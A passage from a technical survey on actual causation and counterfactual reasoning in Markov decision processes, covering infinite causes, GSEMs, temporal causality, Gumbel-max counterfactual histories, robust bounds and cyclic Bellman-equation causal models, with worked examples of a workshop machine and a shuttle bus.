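Finitely many interventions undo the event. The variables they change from their actual values form a finite set that passes AC2, and any such set contains a minimal one. The minimal set can't be empty, because freezing variables at their actual values changes nothing. So if any counterfactual undoes "the return is at least $c$", the event has a finite cause. All its causes are finite, because an infinite one would contain a finite set that also passes AC2 and so would not be minimal.

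The workshop agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ always runs its machine gently and gets a return of 60. Suppose every shift would have gone badly, so that running the machine hard would have broken it at any step. Running it hard at step $t$ would then have earned 10 followed by −14 for the repair, instead of 6 and 6, which lowers the return by $14 \cdot 0.9^t$. This loss is more than 5 for steps 0 to 9, so each of the first ten gentle runs is on its own a cause of the return being at least 55.

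A hard run at step 10 would lose only about 4.88, just short of the threshold. A second hard run at step 12 would lose another 3.95, so the gentle runs at steps 10 and 12 are together a cause. Even if the second hard run came at step 45, it would lose about 0.12, enough to take the total just past 5. We can find causes that reach as far into the future as we like by choosing early changes that bring the loss closer to the threshold. Each cause is finite, but no single cutoff $H$ contains all of them.

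The first step of the argument needs the inequality "below $c$" to be strict. For the event "the return is greater than 0", it isn't, because a return of exactly 0 already undoes the event. Suppose an agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step, whatever it did before, and always earns 1. To bring the return down to 0 we have to change every action, since a single 1 at step $t$ still contributes $\gamma^t$. The set of all the actions is therefore a minimal cause, and it is infinite. (Under the 2005 version, each action would be a cause by itself, because we could set all the others to 0.)

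An infinite set of variables can be a cause, though it is awkward to report. With finitely many states and actions, "the return is greater than $c$" always has a minimal cause if some intervention would make it false. To find one, we take a set that passes AC2 and go through its members in order of time, dropping each one if the set still passes without it. The set that remains after infinitely many steps is minimal, because any member that could be dropped from it could also have been dropped earlier, when the set was larger.

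We still have to check that they pass AC2. At each round, some intervention on the remaining members brings the return to $c$ or lower. Because each variable has finitely many values, we can choose a subsequence of these interventions in which the treatment of each variable eventually stops changing. Each reward depends on finitely many variables, so it eventually stops changing too, and the returns converge to the return under the limiting intervention. These returns are all at most $c$, so their limit is also at most $c$.

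The same procedure fails for the charging station. We go through the robot's trips in order and drop each one from the set we intervene on, since we can spare it. After any finite number of rounds, intervening on the remaining trips still leaves only finitely many visits. In the limit, we have dropped every trip, so we intervene on nothing and the robot visits the station infinitely often.

### Models that specify outcomes directly

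The event graph's equations already determine what happens, so it needs no new kind of model. For cases where the equations don't determine this, such as the step-by-step Bellman equations, Peters and Halpern propose generalized structural-equations models (GSEMs). A GSEM consists of variables, a list of allowed interventions, and a function that assigns a set of outcomes to each context and allowed intervention. An outcome gives a value to every variable. The set may contain one outcome, several, infinitely many or none, and the only requirement is that $X = x$ in every outcome of an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$.

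For an agent that earns 6 at every step, a modeler could specify that $V_t = 60$ for every $t$. If we intervene to set $V_5$ to 100, the function could give 96 at step 4, 92.4 at step 3 and so on back to the start, with 60 at every step after the fifth. This rules out the unbounded solutions only because the modeler has built the bounded solution into the function, so the GSEM doesn't explain why that solution is the right one.

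A GSEM's list of allowed interventions is also useful because it can leave out impossible ones. If a workshop machine is broken and can't run, the list can omit "run the broken machine gently", whereas a structural equation has to give some result for it.

Restricting interventions even makes GSEMs more expressive than SCMs when there are finitely many variables. In Peters and Halpern's example, Suzy turns over one of two shells, and the house then turns over the other. She wins a dollar only if she picks the right one. Both shells end up turned over either way, so no equation can compute her winnings from the final positions of the shells. A GSEM can assign different winnings to the two interventions. (An SCM could do so with an extra variable for Suzy's choice.)

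The definition of actual causation carries over almost unchanged, because it uses only interventions and their outcomes. Since there may be several outcomes, Peters and Halpern define causation relative to a particular one. They also require the intervention in AC2 to be allowed, and it must have at least one outcome in which the event does not occur.

AC3 is unchanged, however, so the problem of minimality remains. Peters and Halpern give the example of a room that cools from 20 to 18 degrees over 20 units of time while the heater is off. Turning the heater on during any interval would have left the room warmer at the end, but so would turning it on for part of that interval. No interval of the heater being off is therefore a minimal cause of the 18 degrees. In this model, the heater being off at a single instant can still be a cause, because if it were switched on at that instant, it might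 stay on for a while. If the modeler disallows interventions at single instants, no cause involving only the heater remains. Peters and Halpern leave finding a definition that works well with infinitely many variables as an open problem. They suggest as one possibility allowing causes such as "the heater was off during some interval", without specifying the interval.

GSEMs also lack a causal graph, so graphical methods such as the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from observed data and the graph, don't apply. Reasoning about GSEMs relies on logic instead. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) gives a complete set of axioms for GSEMs and shows which extra axioms recover familiar properties of SCMs, such as a unique outcome for each intervention. Some axioms need reformulating for infinite models. For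 example, the axiom that a variable takes one of its possible values becomes an infinitely long formula if there are infinitely many values, so the paper uses an inference rule instead.

The composition axiom, which holds in SCMs but not in all GSEMs, is particularly important for actual causes. It implies that if $W$ already has the value $w$, then setting $W$ to $w$ still allows all other variables to keep their values. AC2 relies on this whenever it holds variables at their actual values. In a GSEM without composition, doing so might be enough to prevent the event. The empty set would then satisfy AC2, and AC3 would rule out every other candidate.

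### Causes as properties of infinite courses

In 2022, Coenen and colleagues proposed temporal causality, in which a cause can be a pattern rather than a set of facts. They study reactive systems, such as hardware controllers, which respond to inputs indefinitely. A trace is the infinite record of one run of the system, and a property is any set of traces, such as those in which the robot visits the charging station infinitely often.

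*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) restates and generalizes the definition, which parallels AC1 to AC3. The actual trace must have both the cause property and the effect property, the closest traces without the cause must lack the effect, and no property stronger than the cause may meet these two conditions. Under the simplest measure of closeness, one trace is at least as close to the actual trace as another if its inputs differ from the actual inputs only where the other's do.

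The robot might never have visited the charging station, or might have visited it only at the first step, or only at the first two steps, and so on. All these traces lack infinitely many visits, and each is closer to the actual trace than the one before. No such trace is closest, so a condition on the closest traces is met trivially. Coenen and colleagues avoid this by adding requirements to the measure of closeness. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead change the condition to require that, for every trace without the cause, some trace at least as close to the actual one lacks both the cause and the effect.

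In an equivalent example, this change makes the property "the robot heads for the station infinitely often" the cause of its visiting the station infinitely often. Every trace without the cause also lacks the effect, as required. A stronger property would exclude some trace with infinitely many trips. Any trace that is closer than this one to the actual trace keeps all of those trips and therefore has the effect, so the stronger property fails the condition.

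Finkbeiner and colleagues also prove that a cause in this sense is unique. It contains an input sequence exactly when every sequence at least as close to the actual one produces the effect. An effect lacks a cause only when the same inputs could also have led to a trace without the effect. In an MDP, we therefore have to treat chance events as inputs or hold them fixed. Otherwise, an outcome that depends on chance may have no cause.

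This makes some of the earlier causes easier to state. The infinite cause of "the return is greater than 0" becomes "the agent earns something at some point". In the workshop, if we hold the luck of the shifts fixed, the infinitely many causes of a return of at least 55 become the single property "hard running loses the agent at most 5 points in total". This description is correct but not very informative, because it does little more than restate the event in terms of actions.

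Finkbeiner and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the cause when the actual trace ends in a repeating loop and a Büchi automaton (a finite machine for classifying infinite sequences) can recognize the effect. Such an automaton can recognize that a state is visited infinitely often, but it can't recognize most thresholds on a discounted return, so the algorithm doesn't work for them even though the definition still applies. In the example with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, every threshold between 0 and 10 defines a different set of traces, and there are uncountably many thresholds but only countably many automata.

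In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) study how complicated a cause can be compared with its effect, for several classes of properties. One class is safety properties, whose violations always show after finitely many steps. "The return is at least $c$" is a safety property, which made the finite causes possible. They prove that the cause of a safety property is also a safety property, and that causes likewise stay in the same class as their effects for properties whose truth shows after finitely many steps and for "infinitely often" properties.

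An effect can also have a cause more complicated than itself. In a version of their example adapted to the robot, the robot always goes to the station, and the effect is "it never skips the station, or at some point it skips it and goes there at the next step". This effect doesn't mention infinitely many visits, but to undo it, the robot has to stop going at some point and never resume, so the cause is that it goes to the station infinitely often. The endless descent can therefore arise even for an effect that isn't a tail event.

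Carelli and colleagues prove that in the worst case an automaton for the cause grows exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect's description. Even for safety properties, the worst-case growth is exponential in the size of the system, which would be a serious obstacle for an MDP with thousands of states.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, define a related notion that requires only sufficiency. A set of events is a sufficient reason for an effect if every trace that contains those events has the effect. In their example of a biased arbiter, a single request from the first user ensures that the second user never gets access, so one event can be a sufficient reason for an infinite effect. For the charging station, any infinite set of trips is sufficient and none is minimal, just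 as with actual causes. But Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that when reasons are properties instead of sets of events, there is always a unique minimal one, meaning the most general.

The most general sufficient reason can include events that never happened. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a system in which an output appears if input A occurs at any time or if input B occurs at the first step. If only A occurs, it alone is the temporal cause, but the most general sufficient reason would include both inputs.

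## Counterfactual histories: what would have happened under other actions

To find the causes of a return of at least 55, we supposed that every shift in the workshop would have gone badly. In practice, nobody knows this in advance, so we have to use the record of states and actions that occurred to work out what would have happened under other actions. The result is a counterfactual history, an alternative course of events for the same episode.

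### Inferring the luck and replaying the episode

The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Infer the exogenous noise from the record (often called abduction).
2. Replace some of the recorded actions.
3. Compute the states again, using the new actions and the inferred noise.

When the impatient agent ran the machine hard and it broke, the shift must have gone badly. If we replay that shift with gentle running, the machine survives. If the agent had instead run the machine gently, we would learn nothing about the shift, because gentle running never breaks the machine. The chance that hard running would have broken it would still be one half.

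Tsirtsis and colleagues apply this procedure to an event graph with $T$ steps. They assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other, so the only evidence about $U_t$ is the transition recorded at step $t$. Passing the inferred noise through the state equation gives new transition probabilities for that step, including for states the episode never visited. Together, these probabilities form a counterfactual MDP, and they change from step to step even if the original ones don't, because the noise is inferred separately for each step.

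### The Gumbel-max mechanism

Suppose the machine also has a brisk setting, with reward 8 and a 0.2 chance of breaking. The agent ran the machine hard and it broke. The MDP doesn't determine whether it would also have broken at the brisk setting, because it specifies the chance of breaking at each setting but not whether the machine would break in the same shifts at both.

Tsirtsis and colleagues, following Oberst and Sontag, settle this by assuming a Gumbel-max SCM. Each possible next state $s$ has its own noise $U_{t,s}$, drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, and the process moves to the state with the highest score:

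$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s}\}$$

With Gumbel noise, each state comes next with exactly the probability that the MDP gives it. The same noise applies whatever the action, so we can use a recorded transition to infer what might have happened under an action the agent didn't take.

Let $D = U_{\text{broken}} - U_{\text{working}}$. Under hard running the two outcomes are equally likely, so the machine breaks when $D > 0$. Under brisk running it breaks when $\log 0.2 + U_{\text{broken}} > \log 0.8 + U_{\text{working}}$, which means $D > \log 4$. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^x)$, which is 0.5 for $x = 0$ and 0.2 for $x = \log 4$. Therefore

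$$P(D > \log 4 \mid D > 0) = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4$$

Observing a breakdown under hard running raises the probability of a breakdown under brisk running from 0.2 to 0.4. If the machine had survived hard running, $D$ would be below 0, and the machine would certainly have survived brisk running too. This illustrates counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome stays the same unless the change of action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one.

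### Better actions in hindsight

Tsirtsis and colleagues use the counterfactual MDP to look for a sequence of actions that differs from the record in at most $m$ places and has the highest expected total reward. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best total one can expect from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left, and let $a_t$ be the action recorded at that point. Then

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{R(s,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\big[R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\big]\Big\}$$

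The first option keeps the recorded action and the second uses up a change, so only the first is available when $c = 0$. The calculation starts from $h(s,0,c) = 0$ at the end of the episode and works backwards. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

One test of the method used records from 73 patients with mild to moderate depression who had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. The state was one of five levels of severity, the action was one of eleven session themes, and milder symptoms earned a higher reward. For most patients, changing up to three sessions would have helped only modestly. The expected improvement in total reward exceeded 3% for a fifth of patients. For one patient it was 9.5%, and the changes clustered at steps 10, 13 and 16. The depression had started to worsen again at step 10. The method recommended replacing some sessions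 on cognitive restructuring with behavioral activation, which a clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found sensible.

These improvements are calculated within the model, since no patient received the altered therapy. We should expect some improvement, because the search can always fall back on the recorded actions and so never does worse than the record in expectation. A better sequence also does not show that the therapist chose badly. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that actions can look suboptimal in retrospect even if they came from an optimal policy. The search uses some information about how each step turned out, which the therapist did not have when choosing.

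In experiments with a synthetic MDP of 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the relative improvement was larger when transitions were more random. But the number of different recommended sequences then grew rapidly with $m$, because the best changes depend on how the replay unfolds. A long list of alternatives is hard to use as an explanation, so Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest allowing only a few changes.

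*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, by Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), extends the approach to continuous states such as vital signs. They assume that the state, the action and the next state together determine the noise exactly, so each changed action sequence has a single counterfactual history instead of a distribution over histories. Finding the best sequence becomes NP-hard, however, and they use a version of A* search instead of working backwards.

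### After the record ends

An endless process has no complete record. At any time we have seen $T$ steps, and infinitely many are still to come. Because the noise is independent from step to step, the record tells us nothing about the noise after step $T$. From then on the replay is an ordinary forecast that starts from whatever state the counterfactual history has reached:

$$\text{expected return} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V(S_T)\right]$$

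Here the expectation is over the noise that the record does not determine, and $V$ is the value under the policy the agent will follow after the record ends. In the backward calculation, we discount each later term by $\gamma$ and start from $V(s)$ instead of 0. This is exact if we have already computed $V$. The limit of $m$ changes applies only to the recorded steps, because later steps have no recorded action to change.

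Suppose a workshop with $\gamma = 0.9$ runs its machine hard once, the machine breaks, and the workshop runs it gently from then on. If the record stops right after the breakdown, the expected return is 10 + 0.9 · 40 = 46. It would have been 60 if the workshop had run the machine gently from the start. Hard running earned 4 more within the record, so the whole loss of 14 comes from the forecast. If the record also includes the repair, both histories end with a working machine, so their forecasts are equal and the whole loss lies within the record.

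The recorded luck affects a tail event, such as the machine breaking infinitely often, only through the state it leaves the machine in. This would change if some luck persisted, for example if the machine came from a faulty batch, but then the model would be Markov only if the state included the batch.

### When the record loses its influence

A replay can turn into an ordinary forecast even before the record ends. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally et al., 2024) shows how this happens under the Gumbel-max mechanism. A recorded transition is evidence only about the noise of states that could have come next at that point. For example, a robot may have stood in one corner of a grid while its counterfactual double stands in the opposite corner. If the double's next move can't take it to any square the robot could have reached next, the recorded move gives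 no information about where the double goes. The double's counterfactual probabilities are then those of the original MDP.

Kazemi and colleagues say that the record has one-step influence on a counterfactual state and action if at least one next state can follow both that pair and the recorded step. Because this rule can be too strict, they also define $k$-step influence, which requires such an overlap only somewhere along a path of $k$ steps. They count the condition as met if fewer than $k$ steps of the record remain. Their algorithm removes states and actions that violate the condition from the counterfactual MDP and then searches for the best actions among the rest.

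They tested it on three problems:

- On a 4×4 grid, the recorded agent fell into a dangerous terminal state at step 3 of 11. With $k$ up to 6 the algorithm found no improvement. From $k = 7$ it found a path to the goal with the highest possible value.
- In a model of an epidemic, the recorded policy never vaccinated anyone. Vaccinating the one infected person at the start would have ended the epidemic with a single change, but the algorithm found this only without the influence condition.
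- In a simulation of sepsis treatment, 3-step influence was enough to find the best actions for a patient who had neither died nor gone home by the end. For a patient who died, the algorithm had to relax the condition much further.

The epidemic result is a reason to doubt that influence is always desirable. Vaccinating the first infected person is a good answer to what would have prevented the epidemic, even though one could have given that answer without the record. If the noise is independent and the Gumbel-max model is right, a forecast is the correct counterfactual wherever the record adds no information.

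Overlap is also a poor sign of influence when the recorded transition was certain. A repair always leaves the workshop's machine working, so seeing it succeed gives no information about the noise. If the machine had been working at that step and the agent had run it hard, the chance of a breakdown would still have been one half. The definition nevertheless counts this as influence because both actions can lead to a working machine. Similarly, once the recorded agent on the grid is in the terminal state, every transition keeps it there, so the rest of the record adds no information. Yet the overlap rule still favors paths that lead back to the danger.

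### Several causal models for one decision process

The figure of 0.4 for brisk running came from the Gumbel-max mechanism, not from the MDP. Many SCMs produce the same transition probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, so no amount of transition data can distinguish them. The table below lists three such SCMs for the workshop. Its last column gives the expected return if the workshop had run the machine briskly in the shift when it broke, and gently in every later shift.

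| How the luck of the two settings is related | Chance that brisk running would have broken the machine | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift bad enough for brisk running is also bad for hard running | 0.4 | 54.8 |
| The two settings have independent luck | 0.2 | 58.4 |
| No shift is bad for both | 0 | 62 |

Gentle running would have returned 60. In hindsight, it was the best choice under the first two models, but brisk running was best under the third, so the choice of causal model can reverse the explanation.

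Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities over a family of models instead of choosing one model. With finitely many states and actions, each value of the noise corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every state and action. An SCM is a probability distribution over these tables. Finding the bounds is a linear optimization problem, but the number of tables grows exponentially. Even with three states and two actions, there are $3^6 = 729$ tables. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the same bounds.

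Two assumptions, counterfactual stability and monotonicity, are meant to keep the bounds from becoming too wide. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual history, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely. The Gumbel-max model sometimes violates monotonicity. In one example, an outcome was possible but didn't occur, and the model raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.65.

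For brisk running after the breakdown, their formulas give a range of 0.2 to 0.4, which rules out the third model in the table. The formulas apply the assumptions only to the transition that occurred. If stability also had to hold for a shift in which the machine survived hard running, brisk running could never break the machine in such a shift, and 0.4 would be the only possible value. In a three-state example from the same paper, a transition with an original probability of 0.08 has a counterfactual probability between 0.18 and 0.8. The Gumbel-max model gives about 0.62.

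The bounds also show that the loss of influence depends on the causal model. Suppose the recorded transition had probability 0.5, and the counterfactual action leads to one of two other states with probability 0.5 each. The Gumbel-max model leaves both probabilities at 0.5 because the two actions' possible next states don't overlap. Lally and colleagues' formulas give each a range from 0 to 1, since in some causal models the same luck decides both transitions, and the recorded transition can then determine the counterfactual outcome.

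They then look for policies that do best in the worst case the bounds allow. They compared these with Gumbel-max policies in two grid worlds, sepsis treatment, a frozen-lake navigation problem and aircraft control, using 100 records from a random policy in each. In the more random grid world, the worst-case value averaged −81 for the new policies and −230 for the Gumbel-max policies. For sepsis, the averages were 1,660 and −85. The new policies were bound to score higher because they optimize the worst case, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. They weren't always better on average. For a patient with a catastrophic outcome, the Gumbel-max policy achieved more, though neither policy reliably improved on what was recorded. The average width of the bounds ranged from 0.08 in the more predictable grid world to 0.55 in the more random one.

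An endless future doesn't add to this kind of uncertainty, because after the record ends all the models use the MDP's probabilities. The models can still differ on which state the process is in when the record ends. In the workshop, the probability of the breakdown ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, so the return ranges from 54.8 to 58.4, even though it covers infinitely many steps.

Errors in the transition probabilities, by contrast, affect every later step. If we know only that hard running breaks the machine with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the value of running it hard forever could be anywhere from about 16 to 36. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, combine both kinds of uncertainty for finite records. They replace each transition probability with an interval estimated from data and derive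 bounds that hold for every MDP within the intervals and every SCM compatible with it, under the same two assumptions. The bounds are exact except in one case, where they may be wider than necessary. They then look for the fewest changes of action that would have brought the expected return to a desired level under all these models. For example, a changed drug dose counts as sufficient to save a patient only if it still works when the estimates are somewhat wrong.

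With several agents, one agent's action can also change what the others do later. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025) split the total effect of an action on the outcome into scores for each agent and each state variable.

### Hidden influences on the recorded actions

All these methods assume that nothing outside the model affects both the agent's action and its result. Suppose the workshop's records come from an operator who could hear whether the machine was in good condition and preferred to run it hard when it was. Hard running then looks safer in the records than it is, and even the transition probabilities estimated from them are wrong.

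One can still bound the effect of an action. Say that the operator ran the machine hard in 60% of shifts, and that 45% of all shifts were hard runs that met their target. If the workshop always ran the machine hard, it would meet the target in at least 45% of shifts. In the other 40% we never saw what hard running would have done, so the figure could be as high as 85%. In general, for an action $x$ in state $s$ and a result $y$,

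$$P(y, x \mid s) \;\le\; P(y \mid do(x), s) \;\le\; P(y, x \mid s) + 1 - P(x \mid s)$$

where $do(x)$ means that we impose the action, whatever the operator heard.

For an endless process, solving the Bellman equation once with the lowest possible rewards and once with the highest gives bounds on a policy's value. If each target met is worth 1 point, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every shift starts from the same state, always running the machine hard is worth between 4.5 and 8.5 points out of a possible 10. Discounting keeps this range finite, but it is ten times as wide as the range for a single shift. The calculation also assumes that the machine's soundness varies independently from shift to shift and doesn't affect the next state. If it did affect the next state, the transition probabilities would need bounds as well. These bounds apply to a policy's average result and don't determine how a particular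 recorded episode would have gone.

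## Causal models that keep the loop

Counterfactual histories show how events would have gone under other actions, but not why the agent's policy prescribes the actions it does. Explaining the policy requires the calculation graph, which contains loops. Unrolling these loops produces an endless chain, but we can keep them instead if every intervention still has a definite result, as it does in a discounted problem.

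### Two values that depend on each other

Suppose a shuttle bus runs back and forth between two stops, $a$ and $b$. It earns 1 each time it leaves $a$ and nothing when it leaves $b$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The Bellman equations are

$$V(a) = 1 + 0.9\,V(b), \qquad V(b) = 0.9\,V(a).$$

Each value depends on the other, so the graph has a loop. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V(a) = 1 + 0.81\,V(a)$, so $V(a) = 1/0.19 \approx 5.26$ and $V(b) \approx 4.74$.

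An intervention works as it does in any other SCM. We replace one equation and solve the new set:

| Intervention | V(a) | V(b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Raise the reward at b from 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Set V(b) to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set V(a) to 0 | 0 | 0 |

One extra point of reward at $b$ raises $V(b)$ by 5.26, because the bus returns to $b$ every second step and earns the point again. In the graph, the change shrinks to 0.81 of its size on each lap of the loop, and $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \ldots \approx 5.26$. Setting $V(b)$ to 0 instead cuts the loop, because $V(b)$ no longer depends on $V(a)$. $V(a)$ then falls to 1, the reward from a single trip.

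### Why every intervention has exactly one result

This works for any finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1. Suppose we fix the values of some states at any numbers we like and keep the Bellman equations for the others, which we can call the free states. The remaining equations have exactly one solution:

1. Take any two guesses at the free values, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them at any state.
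2. Put each guess into the right-hand side of the equations. For a given state and action, the rewards and the fixed values are the same both times, and the free values differ by at most $D$. The expected value of the next state is an average of these, so it also differs by at most $D$, and after discounting by at most $\gamma D$.
3. If the worth of every action differs by at most $\gamma D$, so does the worth of the best action.
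4. Applying the equations therefore shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Two different solutions can't exist, because the equations leave a solution unchanged and so would leave the distance between them unchanged too. A solution does exist, because if we start from any guess and keep applying the equations, the results converge to one.

A map that shrinks distances like this is a contraction. It remains a contraction when some of the values are fixed, because a fixed value adds nothing to the difference between two guesses.

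Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, study when SCMs with loops behave like SCMs without them. They call an SCM simple if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take, allowing exceptions that have probability zero. Every loop-free SCM is simple. They don't discuss MDPs, but the proof above shows that the Bellman equations of a discounted MDP also form a simple SCM, provided that interventions on the transition probabilities produce valid probabilities.

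A simple SCM stays simple after any intervention, and it gives every counterfactual a unique distribution. Its arrows also have their usual causal meaning, which isn't true of all SCMs with loops. We can remove variables from it by solving their equations and substituting the results, without changing the effects of interventions on the remaining variables. If we only want to know how rewards and probabilities affect the agent's choice, we can remove all the values this way, which also removes the loops.

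Bongers and colleagues also define arrows in a way that simplifies the workshop's graph. A variable counts as its own parent only if the other variables fail to determine it. In the workshop, $V(\text{working})$ appears on both sides of its own equation, but once we know $V(\text{broken})$ we can solve for it:

$$V(\text{working}) = \max\left\{60,\;\; \frac{10 + 0.45\,V(\text{broken})}{0.55}\right\}$$

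The arrow from $V(\text{working})$ to itself therefore goes, and only the loop through both values is left.

This equation also lets us test exactly whether a value causes an action. If we set $V(\text{broken})$ to 55 instead of 40, a working machine is worth 63.2 and the agent runs it hard. So the low value of a broken machine is a cause of the gentle running, even by the plain but-for test. Nashed and colleagues treat explanations based on values as approximate, but in the cyclic model we can apply Halpern's definition to them directly. Minimal causes also exist, because the model has finitely many variables.

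### Where the guarantee ends

The proof works only when $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the equations for the bus are $V(a) = 1 + V(b)$ and $V(b) = V(a)$. Together they imply $V(a) = 1 + V(a)$, which is impossible. If leaving $a$ also earns nothing, the equations reduce to $V(a) = V(b)$, which has infinitely many solutions. Bongers and colleagues use these same two pairs of equations to show that an SCM with a loop can have no solution or infinitely many.

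An intervention can give a solution to a model that had none, or leave a solvable model without one. At $\gamma = 1$, for example, the original model has no solution, but setting $V(b)$ to 0 gives $V(a) = 1$. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) notes that interventions on these SCMs are always well defined, because the definition of the model doesn't include the variables' solutions. We can always write down the new equations, even if we can't solve them.

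Undiscounted problems have a solution if every policy is certain to reach a terminal state. However, an intervention that prevents the process from reaching one can leave the problem without a solution.

Transition probabilities cause a different problem. The probabilities for a given state and action form a row that adds up to 1, and step 2 of the proof relies on this when it treats the expected next value as an average. Suppose we raise the chance that the workshop's machine survives a hard run from 0.5 to 1, but forget to lower the chance that it breaks. The row now adds up to 1.5. Since $V(\text{broken}) = -14 + 0.9\,V(\text{working})$, the equation for a working machine becomes

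$$V(\text{working}) = \max\{6 + 0.9\,V(\text{working}),\;\; 3.7 + 1.305\,V(\text{working})\}.$$

No number satisfies it, because the first expression is larger than $V(\text{working})$ when $V(\text{working})$ is below 60, and the second is larger from 60 upwards. If the value were computed by repeated updating, it would grow forever.

The contraction survives as long as every row sums to less than $1/\gamma$, or about 1.11 here, but the answers can still be wrong. Suppose we lower the chance of a breakdown from 0.5 to 0.2 and leave the chance of survival at 0.5. The value of running the machine hard once and gently from then on falls from 55 to 44.2, so making the machine safer appears to make running it hard less worthwhile. This happens because the missing 0.3 acts as a chance that the process ends with no further reward. If we raise the chance of survival to 0.8, as we should, the same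 plan is worth 60.4 and the agent switches to running the machine hard.

The remedy is to treat each row as one variable whose possible values are whole probability distributions. In the 2022 version of their framework, Nashed and colleagues suggest saving computing time by varying the general rule behind a set of probabilities, such as a robot's chance of slipping anywhere on a grid. This would also keep the rows valid.

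### What the loop costs

The exact algorithm in the 2022 framework works through the graph layer by layer. It finds the causes of the action in the nearest layer, treats those as the events to explain, and moves on to the next layer. A loop has no layers, so the algorithm doesn't apply. One can still test a candidate cause directly by changing it, solving the Bellman equations again and seeing whether the action changes. But each test requires solving the whole MDP, and there may be a great many tests. For example, twenty rewards with five possible levels each have about 95 trillion joint settings. The layered algorithm also takes exponential time in the worst case, but each of its checks only has to recompute one layer.

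Loops also break the usual rule for reading independence off a causal graph. The rule, d-separation, identifies variables that are independent of each other once we know certain others. Suppose that somebody studies many shuttle buses whose rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ differ, and whose discounted chances of completing each trip, $p$ and $q$, differ as well. All four quantities vary independently, and

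$$V(a) = r_a + p\,V(b), \qquad V(b) = r_b + q\,V(a).$$

Among buses with the same $V(a)$ and the same $V(b)$, $p$ and $q$ are dependent, although d-separation implies that they should be independent. Selecting buses by these two values weights each combination of $p$ and $q$ by $1 - pq$, which can't be written as a function of $p$ times a function of $q$. Bongers and colleagues give a counterexample with equations of this form.

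The replacement is σ-separation. The idea is to solve the equations in each loop, replace them with their solutions, and apply the ordinary rule to the resulting loop-free graph. For the buses, that graph has arrows from both $p$ and $q$ to both values, so the false independence disappears. However, the new rule can miss independences that hold. The old rule remains valid in some special cases, such as a fixed policy with known transition probabilities, where the equations are linear and only the rewards vary, provided that every state's reward varies and does so continuously. This matters to a researcher who wants to infer a causal graph from data, but much less to one who already has the agent's equations and wants to explain a single choice.

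Each value causes the other, which is the drawback a reader of explanations is most likely to notice. Stop $b$ is worth 4.74 because $a$ is worth 5.26, and $a$ is worth 5.26 partly because $b$ is worth 4.74. Both claims are true, since changing either value changes the other, but together they make a poor explanation. Explaining a value by rewards avoids this problem. In general, $V(a) \approx 5.26\,r_a + 4.74\,r_b$, which traces the value of $a$ to rewards without using any other value.

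### Which equation belongs to which value

Algebraically, the equation $V(b) = 0.9\,V(a)$ determines $V(a)$ just as well as $V(b)$, though so far we have assumed that it determines $V(b)$. Causal ordering, which Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon applied to physical devices in 1986, is a way to recover which variable determines which from the equations themselves. One finds the smallest group of equations with as many unknowns as equations, solves it, substitutes the results into the other equations, and repeats. Variables solved for earlier are causes of the later ones that depend on them.

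For the bus, we can write the rewards as two further equations, $r_a = 1$ and $r_b = 0$, each of which can be solved alone. The two Bellman equations share two unknowns and have to be solved together. Causal ordering therefore places the rewards before the values, but it doesn't order the values relative to each other or link either reward to a particular stop.

The algorithm with which Nashed and colleagues pair equations and variables builds on this method. Just as it could misplace the workshop's repair cost, it could pair each of the bus's Bellman equations with the wrong stop:

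$$V(b) = \frac{V(a) - r_a}{0.9}, \qquad V(a) = \frac{V(b) - r_b}{0.9}$$

These equations have the same solution as before, 5.26 and 4.74, so we need an intervention to detect the mistake. If we set $V(b)$ to 0, the remaining equation gives $V(a) = 0$, whereas the correct model gives 1. Requiring a simple SCM doesn't rule out the mistake, because both versions are simple.

Suppose the bus company closes the line at $b$, so that a bus arriving there stops for good and earns nothing more. Then $V(b)$ is 0. A bus at $a$ still earns 1 for its last trip, so $V(a)$ is 1. Closing the line replaces the equation for leaving $b$ but doesn't change the equation for leaving $a$, so each Bellman equation belongs to the state that the agent is leaving.

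### Setting a value by hand

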